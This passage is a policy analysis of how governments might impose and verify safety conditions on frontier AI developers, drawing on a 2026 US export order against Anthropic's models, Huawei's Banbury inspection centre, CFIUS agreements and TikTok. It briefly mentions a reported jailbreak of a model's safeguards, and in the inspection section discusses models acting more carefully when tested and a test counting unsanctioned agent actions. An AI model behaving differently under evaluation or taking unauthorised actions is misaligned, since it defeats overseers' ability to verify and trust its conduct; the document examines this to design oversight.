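The evidence of danger was more doubtful. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government acted after Amazon found what it considered a way around Fable's safeguards. According to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*, Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company said that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) also mentions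 a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had never raised this. If the report was true, the military intelligence ground was much stronger than it looked.

Anthropic's worldwide suspension of both models began to ease on 26 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

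According to Lutnick's letter of withdrawal, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. These commitments are in effect safety conditions, and they resemble a mitigation agreement, but the published terms set no particular tests and name no independent monitor or end date. Lutnick wrote on social media that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, although no statute gives the Commerce Department a procedure for approving models.

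### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

The courts never decided whether the order was lawful. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington. It said the order had cut off its programmers in Canada and caused harm that was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Legion asked the court to set the order aside, arguing partly that it went beyond the department's statutory powers. Anthropic was not a party to the suit and publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter.

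Legion dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). The legal questions remain open, and another administration could send a similar letter. In a separate case, a watchdog group has accused the government of withholding information about a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models (Law360, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). That suit is about access to information and will not settle whether the June order was legal.

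The episode gives some support to the case for using security law, since the government obtained promises about future models within three weeks, which no safety regulator has come close to doing. But the government moved that fast partly by skipping steps that might have improved the decision. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

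An export rule also led officials to the wrong kind of remedy. The right response to the jailbreak was better safeguards, but the department could not use the letter to order those directly. It got them, or a promise of them, because Anthropic badly wanted the licence requirement lifted. A smaller developer that had already published its weights would have had little to bargain over.

The order also affected CFIUS. The CFIUS statute includes technologies controlled under section 4817 in its definition of critical technologies, so a control on a model can bring more foreign investments in its developer under review without a new vote in Congress.

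*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost the models without warning or any contractual remedy. The European Commission warned that such controls "should not be discriminatory". A host state that negotiates safety conditions with an American developer now has to allow for Washington withdrawing the model, whatever the developer has promised. The state could ask for advance notice and a period of continued service, but no developer can guarantee either if its own government orders otherwise.

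Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly way to use the same law. Once officials have identified the technical features that worry them, BIS could publish a temporary control on every model with those features. Developers would then know the threshold before they finished training, and a court could compare the rule with the statute. The control would still apply only to exports, so an American company could offer an unsafe model to Americans without breaking it.

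## What security inspections can and cannot show about an AI model

A host government that gets a company to accept the test condition must still check whether the company complies. Governments have checked foreign firms' promises for years, and three cases have left enough published evidence to judge their methods. Britain examined Huawei's network equipment for a decade, CFIUS monitors a couple of hundred agreements in the United States, and TikTok offered Washington an agreement that officials decided they could not verify. The TikTok case is closest to the safety official's problem because officials had to ask whether an inspector could tell what an algorithm was doing.

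### A laboratory that Huawei owned

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned and funded it. The British intelligence agency GCHQ, and later its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), sponsored the staff's security clearances and approved the yearly inspection programme. In return for access to the British market, Huawei let the centre's engineers study its products' source code, which suppliers rarely show to outsiders.

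The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2016* (2016) counted 30 staff at the centre, and by the end of 2019 there were still only 39. All of them needed the level of clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers, which ruled out many applicants. Between April and December 2015 the centre received 359 applications and made 12 offers. Nine people accepted, and one of them withdrew before starting. A government that wanted cleared AI evaluators would probably also struggle to recruit them, since it would be competing with the AI companies for the same people.

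Inspectors employed by the company they inspect have an obvious conflict of interest, and Britain took several steps to limit it. When the centre needed a new director in 2015, a GCHQ official chaired the interview panel, although Huawei's global head of cyber security also sat on it and Huawei ratified the choice. An oversight board chaired by the head of the NCSC supervised the centre from 2014. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the phone companies. The board made decisions by consensus, but GCHQ could decide if the members disagreed.

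Each year the accountants Ernst & Young audited whether the centre was free of undue influence from Huawei's headquarters. They looked at things like budgets, hiring and whether Huawei supplied equipment on time. The audit for 2019 found that Huawei had seen three reports before the British authorities or phone companies did, all about flaws that the centre rated as low in impact. Huawei had also been late in meeting five of 30 requests for hardware and three of 27 for software. The auditors did not assess the quality of the technical work. The NCSC reviewed that separately, which was sensible because an inspector's independence and competence are separate matters.

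The board also published more than security bodies usually do. In its reports for 2016, 2018, 2020 and 2021, it said it saw no need for a confidential annex, so the public could read the full assessment. Hurel's objection to secret criteria therefore does not apply to every security regime.

### What the inspectors found

The centre carried out two main kinds of inspection. A product evaluation examined one piece of equipment in isolation, and a "solution evaluation" examined a phone company's network with all the Huawei products in it. The centre completed ten product evaluations in 2015, 27 in 2017 and 42 in 2019. The NCSC wanted the centre to look at every relevant product at least once every two years.

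In 2018 alone, the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone companies, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords, weak encryption and programs that an attacker could crash with malformed messages. The centre usually told the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei about each problem at the same time. In rare cases, including in 2019, the NCSC withheld the details from Huawei until British networks had protected themselves.

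Fixing the problems was harder than finding them. In 2019 the inspectors discovered critical flaws in Huawei's equipment for fixed-line networks. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* describes how Huawei patched them on schedule but, in doing so, added a command that switched off some of the product's other defences. Many circuit boards also ran an old operating system that its maker was about to stop supporting. By December 2019 Huawei and the phone companies had updated or replaced 17% of those boards.

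One finding especially relevant to AI concerns programming functions that are unsafe because they make it easy to overwrite a computer's memory by accident. Programmers were supposed to use safer ones under Huawei's own rules, but the inspectors found that they had in places redefined the safe functions to run the unsafe ones. Anyone who checked only the names would have thought the code followed the rules. The inspectors noticed because they could read the definitions. The NCSC concluded that some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of correcting it. Companies can learn to satisfy an inspection without fixing the problems it was meant to catch.

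### Matching the code to the product

A build process turns source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. An inspector can learn about the product from source code only if that code produced the binary running in the network. The simplest check is to build the code again and compare the result with the shipped binary. Engineers call a match "binary equivalence".

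The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed. Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for features that British phone companies had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to hand over all of the code, and it delivered the code again during 2017. The inspectors saw that every new package contained more code than the old one, so they had been working from incomplete code for about six years.

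Having all the code was not enough for inspectors to confirm what was running in British networks, because Huawei's build process gave different results at different times, even when Huawei ran it. Huawei's engineers studied four products from different parts of the business and found the same weakness in each. After a lot of work on both sides, they could reliably rebuild one product, but no British phone company was using that version yet, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*. A year later, the board still could not be confident that the code the inspectors had read was the code in those networks.

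By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds. The NCSC was still unsure that this would last, because Huawei was doing it as a special project for Britain rather than as part of its normal process. Many products also had more than one version to match. Four phone companies used five versions of the same 5G base station, and the inspectors had to examine each.

### Why the verdict got worse

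Every year the board told the national security adviser how well Britain was managing the risk. For 2015–16 it reported that the centre had given assurance that the risks were "sufficiently mitigated", and the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) repeated this for 2016–17. In July 2018 the board said it could give "only limited assurance". It repeated this in its next two reports, and in September 2020 it added that it had seen nothing that gave it confidence in Huawei's plan to improve. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* recorded progress on particular faults but "no overall improvement" in the quality of the software during 2020.

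The change came about because the inspectors had become better at their work and had begun to ask how Huawei made its software as well as what was wrong with each product, not because the products had suddenly deteriorated. The board reasonably treated the discoveries as evidence that the system was working, but they also mean that the reassuring verdicts of 2016 and 2017 came when the centre was missing some of the code.

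The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. It said a range of attackers could exploit the defects, but it knew of none that had done so in Britain.

This finding is useful to anyone who wants security inspectors to work on safety. The British government had set up the centre because of Huawei's nationality, but the inspectors mostly found carelessness, which could occur at a supplier from any country. They could say much less about the original worry, because a deliberate flaw can look exactly like a careless one. Their findings also could not have settled whether to remove Huawei from the 5G networks, since that decision depended on what Beijing might do later.

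Serious inspection also takes many people. The centre had 39 staff to inspect one supplier's products, which they could take apart, while the EU's AI Office started with slightly fewer evaluators for about ten developers.

### What CFIUS agreements contain

CFIUS relies on written promises and on people inside the company who report to the government. It has no laboratory like the one in Banbury. *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024), a review by the GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, counted about five active CFIUS agreements in 2000 and almost 230 at the end of 2022, roughly four times as many as ten years earlier.

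Typical terms require the company to keep certain facilities in the United States, limit who can see sensitive data, restrict the transfer of technical knowledge, or go on supplying the government with a product it depends on. Auditors from GAO read 19 agreements to see how officials check such terms. The sample was too small to represent all the agreements, but it gives an idea of what is common:

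- 17 required the company to appoint people who met set criteria, such as a security officer whom the government had approved.
- 16 let officials enter the premises, inspect records and systems, and interview staff.
- 11 required written policies, for example on what the American company could tell its foreign parent.
- 8 required the company to hire an outside auditor or monitor.

Auditors check whether the company complied over a past period, while monitors work with it continuously and report to the government. The company pays both, but officials can reject the candidates it proposes and comment on the auditors' and monitors' plans. Officials bring specialists on site visits, including Navy engineers, Army chemists and Department of Energy physicists, so an AI evaluator would fit in.

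The work of checking compliance varies a lot with what the company has promised. If it has promised to keep making a component, an official may only have to confirm that it still does. Agreements on data security need technical restrictions and take much more effort to police. Officials at the Department of Defense warned that a more complicated agreement is not necessarily more effective. Most of the terms GAO describes concern things an official can find on a visit or in a file, such as a locked room or a signed policy.

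### How closely anyone checks

In 2022 and 2023, the agencies were behind on their monitoring. The Treasury thought officials should generally visit each company at least once a year, but for many agreements they visited about once every three years. The Department of Defense aimed to give each case officer no more than 15 agreements, but each had about 27. The Department of Energy sometimes declined to lead on agreements in its own field because it lacked the staff. At the time, the Treasury was planning to double its monitoring team.

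A visit every three years would be too infrequent for a developer that replaces its models within months, though it might be enough for a factory whose machines seldom change. A safety condition would therefore need inspections after events such as the end of a large training run or the release of a new model, and the agencies would have to find inspectors at short notice.

When a company breaks an agreement, officials usually work out a plan with it to prevent a repeat. They told GAO that most violations were minor, such as missed deadlines. CFIUS can impose a fine for serious ones, and the maximum at that time was $250,000 per violation or the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. All the member agencies have to agree, and they had no written procedure for reaching a decision, which caused delays.

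By October 2023 CFIUS had made two fines public. The $1 million fine that Demers mentioned was against a company that repeatedly breached a 2016 agreement by failing to set up required security policies and to report properly. The other, for $750,000, was against a company that failed to restrict and monitor access to protected data. CFIUS later disclosed a 2024 fine of $60 million against the phone company T-Mobile, also over access to sensitive data. All three fines were for failures of procedure or access, so they don't show how CFIUS would judge a company that followed every procedure and still released a dangerous product.

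Most agreements have no end date, so they accumulate. Officials had no agreed procedure for the periodic reviews that the law requires, and requests to end an agreement typically took many months. The Treasury accepted GAO's recommendation to write a review procedure, and new rules for ending old agreements followed in 2026. Officials can end an agreement when the foreign owner sells its stake or the company stops making the sensitive product. A model could still be dangerous after either event, because the new owner, or anyone with a copy of published weights, may keep running it.

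### TikTok's proposed agreement

TikTok's recommendation algorithm chooses the videos each user sees, and it learns what to choose from what people watch. American officials feared that the Chinese government could make ByteDance hand over data about Americans or quietly change what the algorithm showed them. The second fear is about the algorithm's behaviour, although the suspected cause is still a foreign state.

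After long negotiations with CFIUS, TikTok submitted a draft agreement of about 90 pages in August 2022. The federal appeals court in Washington summarized the agreement's main terms in *TikTok v. Garland* (2024). A separate American subsidiary with government-approved directors would manage Americans' data. Oracle, an American software company, would store the data and review the source code. Outside monitors and auditors would check compliance, and the government could suspend the app for certain breaches. TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion carrying out parts of the plan without a signed agreement.

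Oracle was also supposed to build the app from the code it had reviewed. This would have avoided much of the trouble in Banbury, where Huawei built the product from code that the inspectors had only read.

The government still rejected the draft. It objected that some data about Americans would keep flowing to China, and that ByteDance's leaders would keep considerable influence over the American business. It also said it lacked the means to check the company's compliance. In its evidence to the court, the Justice Department put TikTok's source code at two billion lines, compared with about 50 million for Windows, and said Oracle expected a review to take three years.

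That works out at about 1.8 million lines a day, so software would have to do nearly all the reading. The inspectors in Banbury used scanning tools for the same reason, and they still needed people to interpret the results. TikTok's engineers would also keep changing the code during the review. The two billion lines appear to cover the whole platform, so a reviewer who cared only about recommendations could have started with a much smaller part.

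Even a complete review of the code would not have been enough to predict what the app would recommend. The code describes how the recommendation algorithm learns and ranks videos, but its recommendations also depend on the data it has learned from and on numerical weights set during that learning, not by a programmer. To find out whether the app favours Beijing's views, an inspector would do better to set up test accounts and record what they are shown. The inspector would then need a standard for a neutral selection, and people disagree about what that should be.

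In December 2024 the appeals court upheld the law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market, deferring to the government's view that the proposed security agreement was inadequate. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. Neither court tried to decide whether inspection could have worked. The Supreme Court relied on the risk to Americans' data and did not rule on whether the fear of manipulation would have been enough to justify the law.

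President Trump put off enforcing the law several times. In January 2026 a new joint venture, in which ByteDance kept just under 20%, took charge of American users' data and the algorithm for the United States. The companies said the venture would retrain the algorithm on American users' data and that Oracle would keep it secure.

Changing the owner was a reasonable response to concerns about the owner, but it would not fix a recommendation algorithm that harms teenagers by showing them what keeps them watching. Governments can also judge similar promises differently, as Canada's settlement with TikTok shows.

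### Why evaluators have to run the model

A large language model is even harder to inspect than TikTok's algorithm. Its developers write the training code, but training produces the weights, which determine what the model will do. An inspector could read every line of the training code, find no mistakes, and still not know whether the finished model will help someone design a pathogen. Nobody can read the weights the way an engineer reads a program. Researchers are working on ways to interpret them, but they cannot yet certify a frontier model by examining its weights.

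In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Engineers had written those instructions into the cars' software, where researchers later found them. If an AI model learned to act more carefully whenever it seemed to be under examination, inspectors would have no such instruction to find.

Access controls can keep a foreign agent away from the model, but a model that nobody has tampered with can still be dangerous because of what it learned in ordinary training.

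Inspectors could confirm that a developer is using the model they tested more easily than they could make the equivalent check with Huawei. They can compute a hash of the tested weights, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single number, and compare it with the hash of the file on the company's servers. They don't have to rebuild the model, which would mean repeating the training. In the data centre example, this would occupy the whole site for weeks, and the second run would probably not produce identical weights.

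Two copies of a model with the same weights can behave differently, because a developer also gives the model standing instructions, puts filters around it and connects it to tools such as a web browser. The developer can change any of these overnight without changing the weights. Engineers faced a similar problem when they had to deal with five versions of one base station. A record of what the evaluators tested should therefore cover the instructions, filters and tools as well as the weights, and the company should have to report changes to any of them.

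The two parts of the test condition require different inspectors. Ordinary site inspectors could help check whether a training run above the threshold took place, by counting chips and comparing electricity use and computer logs with what the company has declared. They could not judge whether the evaluators' tests were adequate or what the results mean for the public.

### How much a test can show

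In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported a test of 122 runs. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them.

About 8% of the runs contained at least one unauthorised action. Someone who watched a single run, as a visiting official might during a demonstration, would have had a 92% chance of seeing no unauthorised action. At the same rate, there would be a 43% chance of seeing none in ten new runs. A CFIUS official can be fairly sure that a door is locked after checking it once, but a model may do the right thing many times in a row and then do something else. Evaluators therefore have to repeat their tests and report how often each thing happened.

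Even if all 122 runs had been clean, the true rate of unsanctioned actions could still have been as high as 2.4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. More generally, after *n* clean runs the rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, so evaluators would need about 30,000 clean runs to show that a model misbehaves in fewer than one run in 10,000. That is a lot for a small institute, but a popular model may carry out that many tasks in a short time once it is on sale.

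This arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent and that the test tasks resemble what customers will ask for. Both conditions are hard to ensure. A model tested on office work may behave differently when a customer lets it manage a computer network, and an evaluator can't try every combination of tools and instructions.

Models may also behave differently when tested. This is harder to correct for, because repeating the same test repeats the error. Evaluators can make their tests look more like ordinary work and compare the results with records of what the model did for real customers. That comparison depends on the developer, which holds the records, and on customer privacy rules.

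Testing is still useful. A dangerous ability found in a test is real, whatever the model does elsewhere, and developers can act on it before release. A clean result, however, needs careful interpretation. The board in Banbury stated how much assurance it could give and why, and lowered its verdict when it learned more. A safety institute could do the same for models, though it could often give only "limited assurance".

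### Which tools to keep

Of the older arrangements, the centre in Banbury is the best precedent for inspecting AI. Its inspectors had an insider's access to Huawei without owing the company their loyalty. They saw unfinished fixes as well as finished products, and they could ask Huawei's engineers how something had happened. Australia's 2026 proposals include a similar role for AI, the embedded evaluator, who is an outside examiner working inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. An evaluator could see training results that the company would never publish and run tests that it had not chosen. The danger is that evaluators may come to see things as their colleagues do. Britain addressed this with a yearly audit of the centre's independence, government control over vetting and a separate review of technical competence, all of which would suit AI evaluators.

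The monitors in CFIUS agreements have a useful legal position, since the company pays them but they report to the government. Most of them would need different skills to test an AI model, because someone who is good at checking whether a firm follows its data policy may not know how to get around a model's safeguards.

Logs need more rethinking. Security logs are kept to show who got in, so they only need to record people, times and files. Logs for an AI agent should mainly record what it did after it got in, including the commands it ran, the other computers it contacted and the instructions it was following. A large developer will produce far more of these records than people can read, so it will probably use other AI models to review them, and someone will have to test those models.

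Companies already have to tell CFIUS when they suspect they have broken an agreement. A rule on AI incidents would need to require reports in more cases, because an agent can break into a computer, even during training, without its developer breaking any agreement. The rule would also have to make developers monitor their agents, as the European Commission's experience suggests.

In the table, "carries over" means that a government could use the tool for safety conditions with little change, and "does not help" means only that the tool does not help in finding out how a model behaves.

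| Tool | What it can show under a security condition | Use for a safety condition | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Back doors and careless programming | Does not help | Still worth doing for the filters and logging software around the model |
| Access logs | Who reached the data or the equipment | Needs changing | Record what AI agents do, and have someone check the records |
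| Monitors | Whether the company follows agreed procedures | Needs changing | Appoint people who can test models, and time their work to training runs and releases |
| Incident reports | Breaches of the agreement | Needs changing | Cover harmful actions by models, including models in training, even if no promise was broken |
| Site access | Who and what is in the building | Does not help | Still useful for protecting weights and for checking whether a large training run took place |
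| Embedded evaluators | How the supplier makes and repairs its products, as in Banbury | Carries over | Give them the right to run their own tests, and audit their independence |

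## Who supports such conditions, and how Washington and the companies respond

Even a government with suitable laws and good inspectors needs political support to impose conditions on a powerful foreign company. Britain's two decisions about Huawei in 2020 show how that support can form. In January the government limited Huawei's role in 5G phone networks, and in July it banned the company from them. A parliamentary committee took evidence from most of the groups involved, so their reasons are unusually well documented.

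### January 2020: limits on Huawei but no ban

In *Foreign Secretary's statement on Huawei*, Raab told MPs on 28 January that phone companies should keep high-risk suppliers out of the most sensitive parts of their networks and away from sensitive sites. Elsewhere, such suppliers could have a share of up to 35%. Officials would decide which suppliers were high-risk by looking at their engineering and at their home country's laws and government. Raab pointed out that the most serious recent attack on British telecoms had come from Russia, although British networks contained no Russian equipment.

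The government was following the advice of the NCSC, which had supervised the inspections in Banbury. The NCSC told the House of Commons Defence Committee that cyber security alone did not justify excluding Huawei completely, according to the committee's *The Security of 5G* (2020). The NCSC also noted that the few governments with complete bans had published no technical evidence for them. A ban would have left Britain with two main suppliers instead of three, so a fault in one company's equipment could cut off more of the country.

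Phone companies could accept the January limits. Vodafone expected no material effect, and BT put its costs at £500 million. They were much more worried about a ban. Vodafone had warned that heavy restrictions could delay 5G by 18 to 24 months and cost the economy between £4.5 billion and £6.8 billion. Phone companies had an obvious reason to choose high estimates, while Ericsson, which reportedly disputed such figures, had a reason to prefer lower ones because it stood to win Huawei's business.

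The American government had campaigned for a ban, and Seal and Morales (2020) described the January decision as a refusal. Forty-two American lawmakers wrote to two Commons committees asking for a reversal, and a State Department official warned that Huawei's presence would threaten intelligence sharing. GCHQ replied that the public 5G network had nothing to do with how Britain shared classified data. Ministers later told the Defence Committee that the dispute had not reduced intelligence sharing.

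### How the limits became a ban

The government's own MPs were harder to satisfy. On 10 March, Conservative rebels tried to amend a minor telecoms bill to end Huawei's role by 2023. The Register's *UK.gov tells rebel MPs to go Huawei* (2020) reports that they lost by 306 votes to 282, cutting the government's usual majority of 80 to 24, and that ministers had to promise a telecoms security bill to win even by that margin. The Irish Times' *Boris Johnson survives backbench rebellion on Huawei’s 5G role* counted 38 Conservative rebels. One of their leaders, Iain Duncan Smith, argued that only Britain's security services thought they could keep the company in check. In April Tom Tugendhat, who chaired the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, said the mood among Conservative MPs had "hardened", according to Fortune (2020).

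On 15 May Washington imposed new sanctions that stopped Huawei and its manufacturers from using American technology to design and make its chips. The three leading makers of chip-design software all had ties to the United States, so Huawei would have to rebuild its supply chain. Britain's NCSC concluded that it could no longer vouch for the security of future Huawei equipment.

On 14 July the Culture Secretary, Oliver Dowden, announced that phone companies must stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and remove what they already had by 2027. The sanctions explain the first requirement much better than the second, because Huawei had made the installed equipment before they took effect. Dowden linked the removal date to MPs who had "sought a commitment" to take the equipment out altogether (*2020 Statement on Huawei*). Meyer (2020) wrote in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei’s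 5G equipment* that the government had given in to the United States and many of its own MPs. President Trump claimed credit, according to NDTV's *Huawei colludes with Chinese state, UK parliament committee finds*.

Dowden expected the year's decisions to delay 5G by a total of two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. The phone companies lost the argument about the ban but had more influence on its timing. BT and Vodafone had warned that faster removal could black out signals in parts of the country, according to RNZ (2020), and Dowden cited the risk of disruption as a reason not to set a deadline earlier than 2027. Chinese threats had less effect. China's ambassador reportedly told business leaders that abandoning Huawei could undermine Chinese plans to build nuclear plants and a high-speed railway in Britain.

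The Defence Committee agreed with the NCSC that Huawei had been a manageable risk before the sanctions. But it thought the government should have started removing the equipment earlier because of the possible damage to Britain's alliances, a concern that no inspection report, however favourable, could have resolved.

### What each group would want from a safety condition

Nobody asked these groups about frontier models in 2020, so the last column of this table is inference. It assumes that a middle-sized country wants an American developer to test its models before release.

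| Group | What it wanted in 2020 | Its likely view of a safety condition |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | A risk they could manage, and more than one supplier | In favour of tests for hacking and weapons, but anxious to keep access to American models and intelligence |
| Conservative rebels | The removal of a company linked to the Chinese state, in line with allies | Divided, because there is no Chinese company to oppose and Washington might object |
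| Phone companies | Low costs, a choice of suppliers and time to adapt | Hospitals and banks that buy AI would like to see test results but would resist delays to new models |
| The American government | A ban | Opposed to a binding rule on American companies |

The rebels did help bring about rules that had nothing to do with China, because the bill they won became the Telecommunications (Security) Act, which put general duties on every network. A government review had already recommended tougher standards, but the rebels made it much harder for ministers to delay legislation. Supporters of AI safety could look for allies in the same way, but Washington, which had little reason to object to duties on British phone networks, would have a reason to object to duties on American AI companies.

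### When the company belongs to an ally

In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum against foreign taxes and fines on American technology companies. TechRadar's *Trump threatens tariffs against any foreign nations taxing US tech giants* quotes the memorandum's objection that such measures expose sensitive American information to "potentially hostile foreign regulators". If a host country's evaluator asked to see an American developer's weights as a safety check, Washington might raise the same objection and treat the host as a security risk.

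Trump went further that August, in a post quoted in Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes*. He threatened countries that had "Digital Taxes, Legislation, Rules, or Regulations" with substantial extra tariffs and limits on exports of American chips. Those words are broad enough to include a duty to test AI models. *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech* (Butler, 2025) reports that he also claimed such rules "give a complete pass to China's largest tech companies". The EU replied the next day that regulating economic activity on its territory was its sovereign right, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025).

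The tariff threat has since become harder to carry out. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that IEEPA, the emergency powers statute, does not authorise tariffs. Trump can still use other trade laws, though these generally require an investigation or limit the size or duration of a tariff. The ruling does not affect the threat to withhold chips. A country that wants to build AI data centres would also worry much more about losing access to chips than about a tariff on its wine.

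The Biden administration, like Trump's, opposed digital services taxes, so a change of president would not necessarily end every dispute. Safety tests, however, require American companies to provide information and perhaps accept a delay, rather than pay a tax. A future administration that wanted similar tests at home might find them easier to accept.

### The threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November 2026 Trump said that American companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centres in other countries. He gave no details and said he had not yet told his officials, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*. IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) points out that Congress has the power to tax and that Trump named no law that would let him impose the charge himself. The government had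 adopted no such measure when news outlets reported the threat.

Trump wanted the data centres at home because he worried that Chinese interests could gain control of American-owned sites abroad, according to TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*. He also wanted the investment. In September he had objected to Google's announced plan to spend €13 billion in Finland, complaining that the company was going there because American permits were too hard to get.

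If a tax on foreign sites became law, a host country would find it harder to bargain over permission to build. In the data centre example, the company accepts the host's conditions because it wants the site. An American company that expected its own government to tax the site might drop the project. The host could still set conditions on the sale of models, which a developer can run from American data centres, but it would lose the chance to inspect computers on its own territory.

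Finland's case suggests that a government can still apply ordinary rules to an American project that has annoyed the president. Within a month of Google's announcement, a Finnish agency ordered a halt at two of the sites because Google's project company had cleared more than 300 hectares of forest without the required environmental assessment. Google admitted it had not met its own standards. This account comes from Freedom Bunker's *In Massive Blow To Google, Trump Threatens “Tremendous Tax” On Companies* (2026), a repost on a weak site, so the details deserve some caution.

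### American conditions inside other countries

The United States also sets conditions on data centres in other countries, because most of the best AI chips are subject to its export rules. American officials have described the security terms of their chip deals with the Gulf states only in general language. When Trump visited the United Arab Emirates in May 2025, the White House said the country had promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to stop others from obtaining American technology. That November the Commerce Department approved large chip sales to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, provided the companies met security and reporting requirements.

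In March 2026 Reuters saw a draft that would have extended this approach to other countries. Foreign governments that wanted large numbers of chips might have had to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees, according to The Business Times' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*. Even a purchase of fewer than 1,000 chips could have needed a licence. An exemption would have required the seller to monitor the chips and the buyer to run software that prevented anyone from linking them into a larger cluster.

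A limit on clusters would have made it harder to train a frontier model in secret, so a safety official might well have welcomed it. But it would not have stopped the owner of a large licensed site from openly training a dangerous model there.

In November the Commerce Department issued a different rule, which took effect on the 19th. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Owners of existing centres that already served such companies had 90 days to get a licence. The threshold is the computing power of roughly 760 H100 chips, about 1% of what the 100-megawatt site could hold. If ByteDance or another Chinese company wanted to fill such a site in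 Australia with American chips, Washington could refuse the licence whatever conditions Australia had negotiated.

The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Ryan Fedasiuk, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Hindustan Times that the four Asian countries had been hubs for chips bound for China or rented by Chinese laboratories. He said the White House had stated that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. American companies are exempt from this part of the rule if the exporter files monthly reports. An American company could therefore train an untested model in Malaysia without the new licence, but a Malaysian company would need one to buy the same chips.

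These are security conditions aimed at China. The November rule even removed the Biden administration's controls on exporting model weights, though those had never taken practical effect. Operators must know who their customers are but need not check whether the customers' models are safe. Fedasiuk thought basic customer checks would often be enough and that the rule's success would depend on enforcement. Enforcement may be difficult, since ASPI cites a Bloomberg report that restricted Nvidia chips had turned up in a Shanghai data centre.

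Washington could use the same licences for safety, for example by refusing chips to anyone who trains a large model without outside tests. A middle-sized host cannot do this because it does not control the supply of chips. But it could ask data centre operators for the customer records they must now keep for the Americans, and use them to find out who might be training a frontier model on its territory.

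### What developers say and do

Some leading developers now call for stricter limits than most governments have proposed. In late November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week pause in the initial training of the company's next model and said he would extend the pause if safety work went too slowly. OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI systems should surpass people, and said developers should agree on common standards while continuing to compete. ASPI reports both announcements.

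Six weeks is a significant delay in this industry, so Anthropic's pause is better evidence of concern than a speech would be. But the company decides for itself when to resume, and no regulator can hold it to its plan. OpenAI's proposal would restrain its competitors as well as itself. That may be sensible, because a company that slows down alone can lose customers to its competitors, but it means OpenAI gives up little by making the proposal before others agree to it.

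Woodward and Rogoyski are more suspicious. They argue that developers need to raise enormous sums, and that some of their announcements about the dangers of their models spread fear and doubt while advertising the models' power. This may explain part of what the companies say, but it does not explain why Anthropic would delay a product it could be selling.

Companies have also asked Washington to protect them from regulators. In 2025, OpenAI and Google argued against state AI laws. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called on Trump to stop the EU from fining American companies. Companies can make these requests and still support testing and incident reports, which large developers already have staff to handle. They are likely to resist much harder if regulators seek the power to delay a release, since a delay could cost a developer months of sales.

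A company that wants to build a data centre has a further reason to sound cooperative. After public anger about data centres became an issue in the 2026 American midterm elections, Google and Meta promised more money and more openness to the communities where they wanted to build, because they needed local consent. A host government can use the same need to get safety commitments, but it should ask for specific ones before it approves the site, when the company has more reason to agree.

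Developers can also make concessions on terms of sale. Britain's competition authority got Meta to change its terms, and British customers of its AI agent have more scope than Americans to seek redress for the agent's mistakes. Meta probably found the change easy to accept because it affected contracts in only one country and did not alter the model.

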